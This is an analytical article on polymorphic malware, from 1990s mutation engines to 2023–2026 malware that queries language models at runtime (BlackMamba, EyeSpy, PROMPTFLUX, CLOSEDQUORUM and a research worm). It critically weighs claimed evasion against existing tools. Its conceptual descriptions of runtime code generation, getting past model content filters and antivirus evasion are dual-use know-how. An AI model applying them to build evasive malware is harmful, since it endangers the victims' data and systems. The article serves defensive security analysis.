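# AI-generated polymorphic malware: BlackMamba and the debate over real uplift

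## How malware changed its appearance before language models

Polymorphic malware is malicious software whose code or file looks different in each copy but does the same thing. Virus writers have produced it since about 1990, mainly to evade antivirus programs that search for known patterns. In early 2023 two security companies, CyberArk and HYAS, demonstrated malware that gets its harmful code from a language model while it runs. A language model is a program that writes text and computer code on request. HYAS named its malware BlackMamba. How much this technique helps attackers depends on what they could already do without a model, which was a great deal.

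### Signatures, behaviour and EDR

Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*, calls the first antivirus products "glorified string-searching programs". When a new virus turned up, researchers looked for a sequence of bytes that appeared in every infected file and in no other program, and added it to the scanner's list. Such a fixed pattern is called a signature. A file hash, a short number calculated from a file's whole contents, can also serve as a signature, but it is more brittle because changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. Either way, the scanner can detect malware only if someone has caught it before and the new copy still matches the signature.

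Behavioural detection recognises malware by what it does on a machine, whatever its code looks like. Ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files, and a password stealer has to read passwords and send them somewhere. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes an antivirus product with several layers, including one that "detonates" suspicious files. Microsoft runs the file in a sandbox, a sealed-off test machine, and records changes to system settings, new and deleted files, code injected into other programs, and network connections. Machine-learning models then assess the file using both that record and the file's own features.

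Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software applies the same idea to computers in daily use. It watches activity on a computer (which program started which, what it opened, where it connected) and raises alerts or blocks the activity. It can detect contact with a command-and-control server, a machine that an attacker runs to send instructions or code to malware and to receive stolen data. Packt's *A cloud was born*, an account of Microsoft's Defender, explains that Microsoft needed to catch deliberately disguised malware, so it shifted its attention from a file's physical attributes to what happens once the file runs.

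Changing a file therefore defeats a signature, but behavioural detection and EDR can still observe the same actions unless the attacker also changes what the malware does. They may miss the malware anyway, because legitimate programs can act in similar ways (backup programs also encrypt files), and an alert can come after the damage.

### Encrypted viruses and mutation engines

The earliest disguise was encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a decryptor, a short routine that unscrambles the body when the program runs. The key changes with each infection, which makes the body look different, but the decryptor stays the same, so defenders searched for it. Nachenberg notes that most decryptors contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, often enough to identify the virus. Such short patterns sometimes matched harmless programs, so scanners tried a few simple decryption schemes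 on the suspected body as a second check.

In 1990 a virus named 1260 varied its decryptor from one infection to the next. Fridrik Skulason, who analyzed it for Virus Bulletin (1990), found that it scattered instructions with no effect among the working ones and sometimes changed their order. The longest sequence shared by all infected files was three bytes, too short to search for. Skulason wrote that detection was still possible because the working instructions were always near the start of the viral code, which always began at the same distance from the end of the file.

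Skulason also worried that published source code let less skilled people make viruses. The 1260 virus was based on a listing printed in a book. Skulason wrote that creating a virus from scratch took a competent programmer, but a novice in assembly language could make a new one in a day or two with annotated source code.

A mutation engine is a component that writes a new decryptor for every infection, and other people's viruses can use it. A virus writer under the name Dark Avenger distributed one in 1992, with instructions. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* likens such engines to do-it-yourself kits, and Cluley's *Server-side polymorphism* similarly notes that less skilled authors could plug Dark Avenger's engine into their own viruses. Polymorphic viruses remained uncommon at first. By mid-1996, according to Symantec, researchers had identified 50 engines, and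 polymorphic viruses made up about 5% of the more than 8,000 known viruses, but only 20 of the polymorphic ones were in circulation.

At first, defenders wrote a separate detection program by hand for each engine. This could take months, and the program could still mistake one virus for another. In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie recall tests in which most scanners missed some of the files infected by viruses that used Dark Avenger's engine, occasionally as many as 10%.

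A better defense relied on the virus body underneath the encryption, which these engines left unchanged. With generic decryption, a scanner runs the suspicious program inside an emulator, a simulated computer where it can do no harm. The virus must decrypt itself to work, and the scanner then searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. Nachenberg, who built such a system at Symantec, reported that researchers could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. The difficulty was deciding how long to emulate each file. A scanner that spent five minutes on every file would catch nearly everything but be too slow to use, while one that stopped too early could miss a virus that began with many pointless instructions.

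### Metamorphic viruses

Beaucamps's *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* explains that virus writers turned to code that changes even after decryption because emulation could defeat simple polymorphism. Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole body from copy to copy, not only its encrypted wrapping, so no constant body appears in memory however long an emulator runs it.

The number of versions that malware can produce determines how many hashes a defender would need, but it is a poor guide to how hard the malware is to detect. Win32/Ghost, a virus discovered in 2000, shuffled the order of its ten subroutines, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or 3,628,800, different versions. But each subroutine stayed the same, and Ször and Ferrie note that a scanner could still find the virus with search strings.

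Some viruses, such as Zmist, were harder to detect. Zmist took a host program apart, inserted its own code between the pieces and rebuilt the program. Viruses of this class kept the same function as their code changed, and many also kept the same order of essential operations. Defenders wrote routines that separated the code into individual instructions and ignored the filler, traced the code's actions in an emulator, or looked for changes in the file's structure that suggested infection. Checking file structure alone risked false alarms, since legitimate compressed programs could have the same structure.

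Win32/Apparition, a virus in Ször and Ferrie's survey, comes close to the idea behind BlackMamba in 2023. It carried its own source code. If the victim's machine had a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, the virus added and removed junk in the source and compiled a new version of itself. Ször and Ferrie thought the method natural, since source code is much simpler to vary than machine code, and considered it fortunate that Apparition never became a major problem. They also thought defenders had less work to do than virus writers. A new polymorphic virus took its writer weeks or months and often failed to spread because of its bugs, while a researcher might need a few minutes or a few days to deal with it.

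### Packers, crypters and servers

Attackers could avoid most of that effort with a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program so that its file looks different and is harder to read. The packed program restores the original code when it runs. *WaveAtlas* (2015), a survey of packers in use, distinguishes commercial products, which are normally sold for legitimate purposes, from custom ones made only to protect malware. A packer sold to hide malware is called a crypter. Attackers can run the same malware through such a tool repeatedly and get a new file each time.

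Packing leaves the original program unchanged, and that program reappears in memory, so defenders unpack files in emulators and sandboxes much as they did with polymorphic viruses. Packing can also make a file more conspicuous. Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware* reports a test in which researchers packed the same set of files with four tools. For three of the tools, more than ten antivirus products flagged 96.7% of the packed files. The researchers concluded that many products treated packing itself as a sign of malware.

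By 2007 criminals had moved the polymorphic engine, the code that varies the malware, from the victim's computer to a server. The best-documented case is the Storm worm, which built up a large network of infected machines. Mathur and Kapoor (2007), in *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables*, monitored thousands of addresses that hosted Storm and related malware, and found that the servers released a modified file about every 15 minutes. *The Storm Worm* (Schneier, 2007) puts the interval at about 30 minutes. Because the engine stayed on the server, researchers could study only its output.

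The malware's encryption key changed a couple of times an hour, its decryptor every couple of days, and its decryption method after anything from a week to more than a month. A signature for the decryptor therefore worked for a day or two. Mathur and Kapoor tested 60 samples, collected over roughly a month, against 26 scanners. They found few exact signature matches, and no vendor was consistently accurate. Heuristics, which are rules about suspicious features rather than exact patterns, did better. The files still shared structural traits such as size and section layout, though rules based on such traits can also flag clean files.

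### How common unique files already were

*Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, presented by Li, Roundy and colleagues in March 2017, used data that Norton antivirus customers had agreed to share. Of the known malware files in that data, 75% appeared on only one machine in 2012, and 86% did in 2015. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) reports the same of about 96% of the malware files that its product detected and blocked. The two companies counted different populations, so the difference between 86% and 96% does not necessarily show an increase. Both counts indicate that most malware files were ones nobody had seen before at least five years before BlackMamba.

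Those shares are of files, and the proportions differ for malware families. Li and colleagues examined 800 families in data from 2014 and found that 31% spread only as files that each appeared on a single machine, while 60% had no such files. Many malware authors apparently did not use this kind of variation.

Being unique does not make a file suspicious either. Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011) collected reports from 20.7 million Windows machines and found that over half of all files, including harmless ones, appeared on only one machine. In the Norton data, harmless one-machine files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1, partly because some ordinary software generates a new program file on each computer. Malware can hide among these harmless files. Li and colleagues built a classifier that used only static features, which are visible without running the file. It caught 92% of the malicious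 one-machine files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones. That is impressive for files no one had seen before, most of them heavily disguised. But if the same error rate applied to all harmless one-machine files, every 92 correct detections would come with about 112 false alarms.

Antivirus products combine several detection methods. Microsoft gives the example of a customer who downloaded a new variant of the Spora ransomware in April 2017. No signature matched, but the file had suspicious traits, so the antivirus program held it back and sent a query, and then the file itself, to Microsoft's servers. A classifier there judged it more than 95% likely to be malicious, and the program removed the file within eight seconds of the first query. This is a success story chosen by the vendor and comes without a failure rate, but it shows that antivirus software can detect malware it has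 never seen before.

Malware was already running harmful code only in memory, without saving it to disk as a readable file. The body of an encrypted virus was visible only in memory, and by 2017 Microsoft was listing defences against "file-less" attacks. Attackers also sent their traffic through services that other people use, where it attracts less attention than a connection to an unknown server. Storm's traffic ran over Overnet, a peer-to-peer file-sharing network. Later malware took instructions from social-network posts and cloud storage accounts, years before it could have queried a language model.

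### What would count as an advantage

Malware authors can use a language model in two ways. AI-assisted malware is written with a model's help before release. It doesn't need to contact a model afterwards, and defenders encounter it as they would any other program. Runtime generation means the malware gets code or commands from a language model while running on the victim's machine. Such malware can get its variation from a remote server, as Storm did, and can produce new code as it runs, as Apparition did. If the model is remote, the malware must also connect to it, which gives defenders something else to look for.

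In both cases, the relevant measure is uplift, which is what an attacker gains from a model beyond what the best existing tools would have given. In a hypothetical example, a security product detects 90% of a collection of malware files. Detection falls to 40% when the attacker runs the files through a packer, and to 38% when a model rewrites the same original files. The model lowers detection by 52 percentage points compared with the untouched files, but the packer lowers it by 50, so the model's uplift is 2 points.

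Uplift may also come from lower cost, greater speed or less need for skill. A model that only equalled the packer's 40% would still help an attacker if it worked faster or for less money. Uplift can also differ from person to person. A beginner who could not get the packer to work, but could describe to a model what he wanted, would gain the full 52 points because his files would otherwise have stayed at 90%, while an expert would gain only 2. How many such beginners there are is an open question. Dark Avenger's engine came with instructions in 1992, and in 2017 Li and colleagues wrote that tools for disguising malware were inexpensive or free.

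## The 2023 demonstrations by CyberArk and HYAS, and the first replies

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within four months, CyberArk and HYAS had each published a proof of concept for AI-generated polymorphic malware. Both companies used OpenAI's models, whose content filters did not stop them. Both said such malware would get past security products, but neither published a test that could show how much the model contributed.

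### CyberArk's design

Malware usually carries its harmful code with it, which gives security products something to detect. On 17 January 2023, two researchers at CyberArk, an identity-security company, proposed leaving that code out. *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* (Shimony and Tsarfati, 2023) describes a program that arrives able to run code and communicate with ChatGPT and a command-and-control server. It periodically requests new functions from ChatGPT and receives them as text.

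Their main example is the file encryption that ransomware needs. The server sends the malware a command to encrypt a file with a particular key, and the malware requests a function from ChatGPT that can do it. The malware runs the function on a test file with known contents and sends the result to the server, which attempts to decrypt it. If the decryption succeeds, the server sends a command to encrypt the victim's files. If not, the malware requests another function and repeats the test. It can also delete the code it received, which leaves investigators less to study.

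The check was necessary because ChatGPT could write code but not test it. In a company podcast, CyberArk's *Hacking ChatGPT* (2023), Shimony said that the code did not always work as intended and that the project had taken several weeks of part-time work. He also said that the authors had added the malware's "brain", the logic for testing functions and the communication with the server. Shimony had found more than 100 software vulnerabilities and had a background in malware development, so the demonstration is little evidence of what a beginner could have built.

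In their summary, Shimony and Tsarfati claim that the malware "can easily evade security products" at very little cost to the attacker. In the body of the post, they argue more narrowly that a product that relies on signatures has little to match, because the file on disk contains no harmful code and the functions that arrive later can differ each time. This follows from the design, but it does not mean that the malware would escape behavioural detection, since it still has to encrypt the victim's files.

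The post contains no detection test. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* reports that the malware could evade most of the products CyberArk tested it against, but doesn't name the products or give any figures. When the podcast's host asked which systems the researchers had tested it on, Shimony talked about operating systems and named no security product. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate ChatGPT's Ability to Generate Evasive Polymorphic Malware* (2023), an AI-written entry in an international incident database, nonetheless repeats the claim that the malware can evade "most anti-malware tools".

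Shimony himself suggested a way to detect the malware. He told the podcast that its network activity did not look malicious, but that a program other than a browser contacting OpenAI's servers was "pretty worrisome" and should raise a red flag. Such a connection is easier to spot in organisations where few other programs use OpenAI's models.

Shimony and Tsarfati presented a version named ChatyCaty at the Hack in the Box conference on 21 April 2023. In the talk's abstract, HITB's *ChatGPT* (2023), they describe testing functions in an isolated environment before the malware loads and runs them. They argue that polymorphic malware is costly to develop and that ChatGPT removes this cost. Their slides, Shimony and Tsarfati's *ChatGPT*, give half a cent as the price of 210 tokens, the word fragments by which OpenAI charged for text. The code was cheap, but so were the older disguise tools, and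 Shimony and Tsarfati had still spent weeks on the program around it. The abstract again calls the malware very difficult to detect but gives no figures. Tsarfati later told CSO Online that ChatyCaty was an open-source project demonstrating "an infrastructure for creating polymorphic programs", rather than a particular kind of malware.

The first detailed rebuttal had come in February. In *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023), published on his site MalwareTech, the malware researcher Marcus Hutchins called CyberArk's claims "either misleading or false". He reported that CyberArk's sample code did not work. He argued that the scheme had several points of failure and depended on ChatGPT failing to detect and block the malicious use. Criminals could already buy crypting services, which disguise malware, and Hutchins considered these far better at evading modern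 antivirus products.

He also objected that CyberArk had used Python, which Windows does not run without extra software. An attacker can package a Python program with a loader that runs it, but then varying the code inside the package is pointless, because encrypting it with a changing key would disguise it better. This is a good objection to code that ships inside the package. It is weaker against functions that arrive after the program starts, although defenders can still examine the package.

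Hutchins did not report a detection test either. His complaint that ChatGPT was bad at writing code was about the models of early 2023, and it weakens as models improve. Better models do less to weaken the comparison with crypting services, because even a model that writes flawless code has to outperform services criminals can already buy. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) still lists AI polymorphic malware among the claims that do not hold up. The post draws on an interview with Hutchins, who by then worked for Expel, a security company.

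### BlackMamba

HYAS (2023) announced BlackMamba on 7 March. It is a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, including passwords and credit card numbers. Jeff Sims, HYAS's principal security engineer, presented it in a blog post, according to eSecurity Planet's *BlackMamba PoC Malware Uses AI to Avoid Detection*.

The BlackMamba program that reaches the victim looks harmless. When it starts, it contacts OpenAI, requests keylogging code and runs the reply as part of itself. The harmful code stays in memory, and the program requests it again at every run, so the code can differ each time. BlackMamba then sends the stolen keystrokes to a Microsoft Teams channel that the attacker controls. Many organisations use Teams for workplace chat, so this traffic can look ordinary.

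HYAS calls the malicious component "truly polymorphic". That is a fair description of the component, but the post describes no variation in the program that requests the code. Defenders who obtained a copy of that program could look for it with an ordinary signature, unless the attacker disguised it with an older method such as a packer. Every version of the requested code also performs the same task, recording keystrokes.

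The main difference from CyberArk's design is that Sims wanted to do without a command-and-control server. No machine run by the attacker delivers or checks BlackMamba's code, so EDR software has no such contact to detect. The malware still depends on OpenAI, which could block the account that requests the code, and Microsoft, which could close the channel that receives the keystrokes.

Without the server, the code is also harder to check. CyberArk's server could confirm that an encrypted file would decrypt correctly. Malware without one can do little more than make a crude check, such as whether the code runs at all, and try again if it fails. A keylogger can pass that check and still miss half of what the victim types. The post gives no failure rate, but HYAS conceded in *EyeSpy* (2023), the paper on its next demonstration, that generating code with a model and running it immediately can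 be "inherently error-prone".

### The zero-alert result

HYAS said it had tested BlackMamba "many times" against an EDR product that it described as industry-leading but did not name, with "zero alerts or detections". It concluded that such malware was "virtually undetectable by today's predictive security solutions".

"Many times" could mean ten or a thousand. If the product has a fixed chance *p* of raising an alert on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of *n* silent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten runs, this is still about 5% when *p* is 26%, so ten silent runs would not rule out a product that catches the malware a quarter of the time. For 100 runs, it is about 5% when *p* is about 3%. More runs give a better estimate for this product as HYAS had set it up, but they provide no evidence about other products.

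A bigger problem is that HYAS reported no comparison with the same keylogger written by hand, so zero alerts cannot show that the model caused the evasion. If the product also missed the hand-written version, it did not recognise that way of recording keystrokes, and the model contributed nothing to the evasion. If the product always caught the hand-written version but never the generated one, generating the code at runtime probably helped. Even then, measuring uplift would require a third test, with the hand-written keylogger disguised by a packer.

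Holland (2023) raised the same question on 23 March in *The Brass Tacks of AI and Cybersecurity*. Matt Holland, a co-founder of the security company Field Effect who had spent years in Canadian intelligence, asked whether HYAS had tried the original hand-written keylogger. He also asked whether the EDR product was fully licensed, up to date and properly configured, since trial versions sometimes lack features, and whether the tester had started the malware with administrator rights, since some products restrict actions less when they seem to come from a legitimate user. A lack of alerts on the machine does not mean that the product recorded nothing, because EDR software also sends records to a central server, where analysts may spot what the automatic rules missed.

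Holland suspected that the product did not recognise the keylogging technique, was out of date or was not fully licensed, or that HYAS had ignored the records sent to the server, but he admitted that he had no evidence for this "gut feeling". He thought that in real use even basic EDR software would detect an unsigned program making network connections, and would detect the keylogger if it could recognise the technique. He argued that there are a limited number of ways to record keystrokes and that rewriting the surrounding code does not hide them. But he acknowledged that EDR developers have to limit both false alarms and the load on the computer, so a product may be able to detect a keylogger and still raise no alert.

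Press reports mostly repeated HYAS's conclusion. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) mentions that HYAS had not identified the product, but describes the tests as "often resulting in zero alerts", which implies that some runs raised alerts, whereas HYAS had reported many tests and no alerts. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Can Generate Mutating Malware That Evades Modern Security Techniques* goes further and describes polymorphic malware from ChatGPT as "almost impossible to catch" with EDR.

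### SentinelOne's reply and its own test

SentinelOne, which sells EDR software, replied in March 2023 with *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware*, which argues that none of BlackMamba's techniques was new. It points out that attackers had long used polymorphism, kept harmful code in memory and hidden their traffic in legitimate services such as Dropbox and Amazon's cloud. SentinelOne also says that its own product and several others can observe what such code does, so keeping the code off the disk is not enough to evade them.

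The history supports SentinelOne's point that the ingredients were old, but this does not fully answer HYAS. HYAS had argued that an attacker could combine behaviours that products usually detect in an unusual way, and that a product's detection model might not recognise the combination as malicious. However, HYAS's test did not isolate this effect, and a human programmer can also create such combinations.

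SentinelOne supported its reply with a video demonstration. According to SentinelOne (2023), its staff had ChatGPT write a keylogger that also deleted the backup copies Windows keeps of files. They moved the code into a script by hand, packaged it as a program and ran it, and SentinelOne's product detected and stopped it.

SentinelOne tested AI-assisted malware whose harmful code was already in the file when the program started. The test therefore did not cover BlackMamba's central feature, which is requesting its code while running on the victim's machine. The company's written reply describes this design correctly, but its video page defines a "BlackMamba-style attack" as generating code and then packaging it for delivery, which leaves out the runtime step.

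SentinelOne's test program also deleted backups, which BlackMamba, as HYAS describes it, does not do. Ransomware often deletes backups so that victims cannot restore their files, so the deletion is a well-known warning sign. SentinelOne does not say in its account what triggered the detection, so it could have been the deletion rather than the keylogging. A closer test would have left out the deletion and had the program fetch its code from OpenAI at each run. The video shows one product stopping one program that ChatGPT had written, which is about as narrow a result as HYAS's.

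All four companies sold security products. Alarming demonstrations brought attention to CyberArk and HYAS, while SentinelOne and Field Effect had reason to reassure customers that the software they already had was good enough. SentinelOne's post ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration of its product. These commercial interests don't make the technical arguments wrong, but none of the companies published a comparison that could have made it look bad.

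### EyeSpy

HYAS published a second proof of concept, EyeSpy, on 2 August 2023. Sims told VPNOverview that it was "a whole different animal than BlackMamba" and that the two shared only polymorphism. BlackMamba always has the model write a keylogger, whereas EyeSpy has the model choose what to do as well as write the code.

EyeSpy first generates code that lists the programs running on the machine. The model then matches some of those programs with one of three spying functions: capturing the screen, the clipboard or the microphone. EyeSpy generates the code for a function only when the victim uses a program matched with it. In HYAS's video, EyeSpy generates code to record the microphone when the victim starts using Zoom.

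EyeSpy also repairs generated code that does not compile or fails while running. It sends the code and the error message back to the model, asks for a corrected version, and repeats this until the code runs without an error. This is an improvement on just trying again, because the error message gives the model information about what went wrong. But it is a weaker check than the one in CyberArk's design, which tested whether the result was right. For example, code that records silence from the wrong microphone can run without an error.

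The company's marketing went well beyond this. A HYAS press release calls EyeSpy "fully autonomous" and says that it "continuously evades detection". *Introducing EyeSpy* says that the malware chooses its own targets and attack strategy, but in the technical paper it chooses among three preselected functions. The paper also describes EyeSpy as not fully weaponised, and the demonstration version wrote its list of running programs to a file on disk. HYAS argues at length that EyeSpy would be hard to detect but reports no test against a security product.

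The paper discusses a more ambitious design, in which the model would invent the malicious behaviour as well as write the code for it. New behaviour could hinder behavioural detection even where new code alone would not. HYAS decided against this design for EyeSpy because the results would be less predictable, and the malware may fail to collect the data its operator wants. An attacker would face the same choice between varied behaviour and reliable results.

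In a 2024 article for IBM, which also sells security products, Kosinski quotes Ruben Boonen, who runs simulated attacks to help the company's clients find weaknesses. Boonen had looked at the technical details of BlackMamba and EyeSpy and did not think either would succeed in such attacks. This was his expert judgement rather than a test result, and he thought models might improve enough to change his mind. At that point, IBM's researchers had not found any attackers using AI to generate new malware.

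## Malware that calls language models, found since 2025

In mid-2025, researchers began to find malware, other than security companies' demonstrations, that contacts a language model while it runs. Some of it came from attackers, some from academics, and some from unidentified developers. The model rewrites the malware's code, writes code or commands for the malware to run, or selects the malware's next action.

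The difference matters for detection because rewriting changes the malware file itself, whereas in BlackMamba only the code it requested could vary. A model that picks an action from a list adds no new code. Of the malware described here, only PROMPTFLUX was designed to have a model rewrite it, and there is no evidence that it harmed anyone.

### Rewriting the malware: PROMPTFLUX

Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025 and described it that November in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs other malware. It opens a decoy installer to hide its activity, sets Windows to restart it at the next login, and tries to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders. A module named "Thinking Robot" periodically requests new code for evading antivirus software from Gemini, Google's language model.

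In the version with that module, the author had disabled the function that updated the program, so it only saved Gemini's replies in a log. Another version prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code. Each rewrite had to keep the decoy, the Gemini API key, and the instructions for the next rewrite. If this worked, PROMPTFLUX would be metamorphic, like the virus Apparition.

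Apparition only added and removed junk in its source code, whereas a language model can make a mistake anywhere in the program. Each version of PROMPTFLUX produces the next, so one bad rewrite can end the chain. If each rewrite independently has a 95% chance of working, the chance that 24 hourly rewrites all work is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. At 99% per rewrite it is about 79%, so a better model would help a lot. CyberArk's design tested its new functions before using them, but Google describes no step that tests a new version of PROMPTFLUX before it replaces the old one.

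The access key is another weak point. Every version of the malware has to carry it, so defenders can search for it unless the rewrite disguises it, and Google can cancel it.

Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network. Some features were incomplete, and the program limited its own calls to Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Google did not identify the author but thought the file names were typical of financially motivated criminals.

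### Writing commands and code

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a real operation. In June 2025, APT28, a Russian government-backed hacking group, was using it against Ukraine. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, calls it LAMEHUG. The victim sees a program that generates images. In the background, the program queries an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, hosted on Hugging Face. The model writes Windows commands that collect details about the computer and copy the user's documents. PROMPTSTEAL runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to a server the attackers control.

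APT28 could have put these commands in the program, since the task is the same every time. Leaving them out defeats a signature that looks for the commands, but as with BlackMamba, defenders can search for the program's requests to the model instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found newer samples with added obfuscation (code made deliberately hard to read), which suggests that APT28 did not think generating the commands disguised the program well enough.

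Attackers also used QUIETVAULT in real operations, according to Google. It steals the access tokens that programmers use for GitHub and NPM, two services for sharing code. It then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for other secrets, and uploads what it finds to a public GitHub page. The attacker doesn't need an account with a model provider, but the search works only on machines that have these tools.

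PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first ransomware powered by AI, was an academic prototype from New York University. It has a model write scripts while it runs, and the scripts search the victim's files, steal them and encrypt them, on both Windows and Linux. ESET had found a working file but no attack, and one cannot tell from a file alone whether its author is a criminal or a researcher. The same caution applies to several later discoveries.

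HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, is closer to BlackMamba than PROMPTFLUX is. It requests source code from Gemini, then compiles and runs the reply in memory. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), this code downloads and starts another piece of malware. Unlike an open request for a keylogger, the request would not look malicious to anyone who didn't know its purpose, so a model provider would have trouble refusing it. However, the generated code only fetches the final malware, which defenders can still detect in the usual ways when it arrives.

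Google suspected that HONESTCUE was still a proof of concept, developed by one person or a small group with limited technical skill. All the samples came from one account on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and Google thought the developer might have been testing whether those products would detect them.

Attackers can also use a language model to disguise malware before releasing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of useless code that Google believes a language model wrote. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Malware has used filler code since the 1260 virus, but a model can write filler that resembles an ordinary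 administrative program. The filler can also be easy to spot, as in CANFAIL, where comments in the source code identify the unused blocks.

Both families are AI-assisted malware, and both were part of real intrusions, which Google has not reported for PROMPTFLUX or HONESTCUE.

### Choosing the next step

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two pieces of malware that send questions to OpenAI's models. The first is an infostealer, a program that collects data such as browser cookies and system information. Its stealing functions work without the model.

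The infostealer makes four kinds of request to a language model. Two return the name of a technique, one for evading detection and one for disguising communications, but the malware only logs the names and never applies the techniques. The third returns a delay of one to five seconds, which the malware observes but which has no practical effect. The fourth returns a harmless-sounding message, which the malware attaches to the stolen data with a label describing the transmission as enhanced by a language model. Unit 42 calls this "AI theater" and notes that the extra traffic makes the malware easier to notice. The samples sent the stolen data to an address on the victim's own machine, so they may have been tests.

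Unit 42's other case is a dropper for Sliver, an open-source attack-simulation tool that criminals also use. Before starting Sliver, the dropper sends GPT-4 a description of the computer, including the running programs and the security software. GPT-4 returns a yes or no, a confidence level and a reason, and the dropper proceeds only if the answer is yes. In one logged run, the answer was no because the description included a monitoring tool.

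Malware has long made this kind of check with a built-in list of programs to avoid. A model can account for combinations that the list's author did not think of. Using a model also keeps the list out of the file, so analysts may not be able to tell what the malware is avoiding. This dropper lost part of that benefit because it saved the model's explanations in a log on the victim's machine. The model's decision does not disguise Sliver once it starts.

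PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that ESET discovered, gives the model a larger role. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and a goal, and Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and the place on the screen to perform it. ESET reported that the malware used this to keep itself pinned in the phone's list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that the goal was not fixed in the main request, and concluded that the developers had designed the module for other tasks too.

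This could be a real advantage over a script that taps at fixed positions, because screen layouts differ between phones. It makes the malware more flexible but does not disguise it. PROMPTSPY also still has a command-and-control server, which its operators can use to replace the Gemini key if Google cancels it. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

### CLOSEDQUORUM

CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and it operates without a command-and-control server. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as the first publicly documented Windows malware that leaves the choice of its next action to a panel of commercial models. Fetterman works at Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco. The group found the program with CAIRN, its toolkit for tracking malware that uses AI.

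The malware queries up to four models in turn: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Each votes for an action, and the one with the most votes wins. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists the main options:

- *steal* starts three data-theft functions at once.
- *inject* hides malicious code inside another running program.
- *persist* makes sure that the malware survives a restart.
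- *move* did nothing in the sample that Talos analysed, because the developer had not written the function behind it.

DeepSeek's vote decides ties. If one model refuses or does not respond, the others can still reach a decision, and if they all fail, the malware waits and tries again.

CLOSEDQUORUM has no known victims. Fetterman has no confirmation that anyone has deployed it, though traces in the program connect its developer to posts about payment-card fraud on criminal forums from 2025 onwards. The public version has placeholders instead of access keys, so Talos worked out the design from the code and never saw a complete run.

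Fetterman rightly argues that such malware shifts effort from the attacker to the machine, which can carry on while the attacker sleeps, but ordinary malware can do this too. A program that always stole the passwords first and then made itself persistent would need neither an operator nor a model. The models add something only if their choices are better than a fixed order. With so few options, they have little room to improve on one, and nobody has tested whether they do.

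The drawbacks for the attacker, according to Fetterman, are refusals, usage limits, badly formatted answers and dependence on commercial providers. Defenders can't simply block the providers' addresses, because legitimate programs also use them. They can look for a program that contacts several providers and either reads stored passwords or hides code in other processes, a combination that Talos expects to be much rarer. An ordinary signature can also match the menu and the functions behind it, because they are part of the file.

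Talos has since found attackers using a new command-and-control framework with AI built into it, as Raghuprasad (2026) reported in *NIK C2* on 29 October. Such frameworks are software for managing infected machines.

### A worm that runs its own model

Most of the programs above stop working as intended if a provider cancels an account. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype worm they built that needs no commercial provider. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Theirs runs an open-weight model on infected computers that have a suitable graphics processor, and copies on weaker machines send their prompts to those computers.

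The worm generates a plan of attack for each machine it finds, revises the plan if an attempt fails, and then installs a copy of itself. Its method of breaking in therefore varies, but the paper does not present the worm as malware that rewrites itself to evade signature detection.

The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had given common vulnerabilities. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. It also read published warnings about three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended, and used them to exploit those vulnerabilities.

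These results are strong evidence that a small model can direct a spreading attack without human help. The researchers chose not to give the worm any means of hiding its activity, so the results don't show whether it could evade detection.

### Google and its critics

In a November 2025 report, Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers were using malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. The report covered five malware families, three of which Google had seen in real operations: PROMPTSTEAL, QUIETVAULT and FRUITSHELL. FRUITSHELL gives an attacker remote control of a computer and contains text meant to mislead security products that use language models, but Google does not describe it as calling a model itself.

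Only two of these families used a model during real attacks, and neither rewrote its own code. Google Threat Intelligence Group says plainly that PROMPTFLUX was experimental, but only after a summary that mentions self-disguising code alongside active operations. A reader who stopped at the summary could easily conclude that attackers were already using self-rewriting malware.

Ars Technica took nearly the opposite view, reporting that the five families did not work and were easy to detect. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, told the site that progress was very slow given that the technology's boom had begun three years earlier, and that the samples were not a credible threat.

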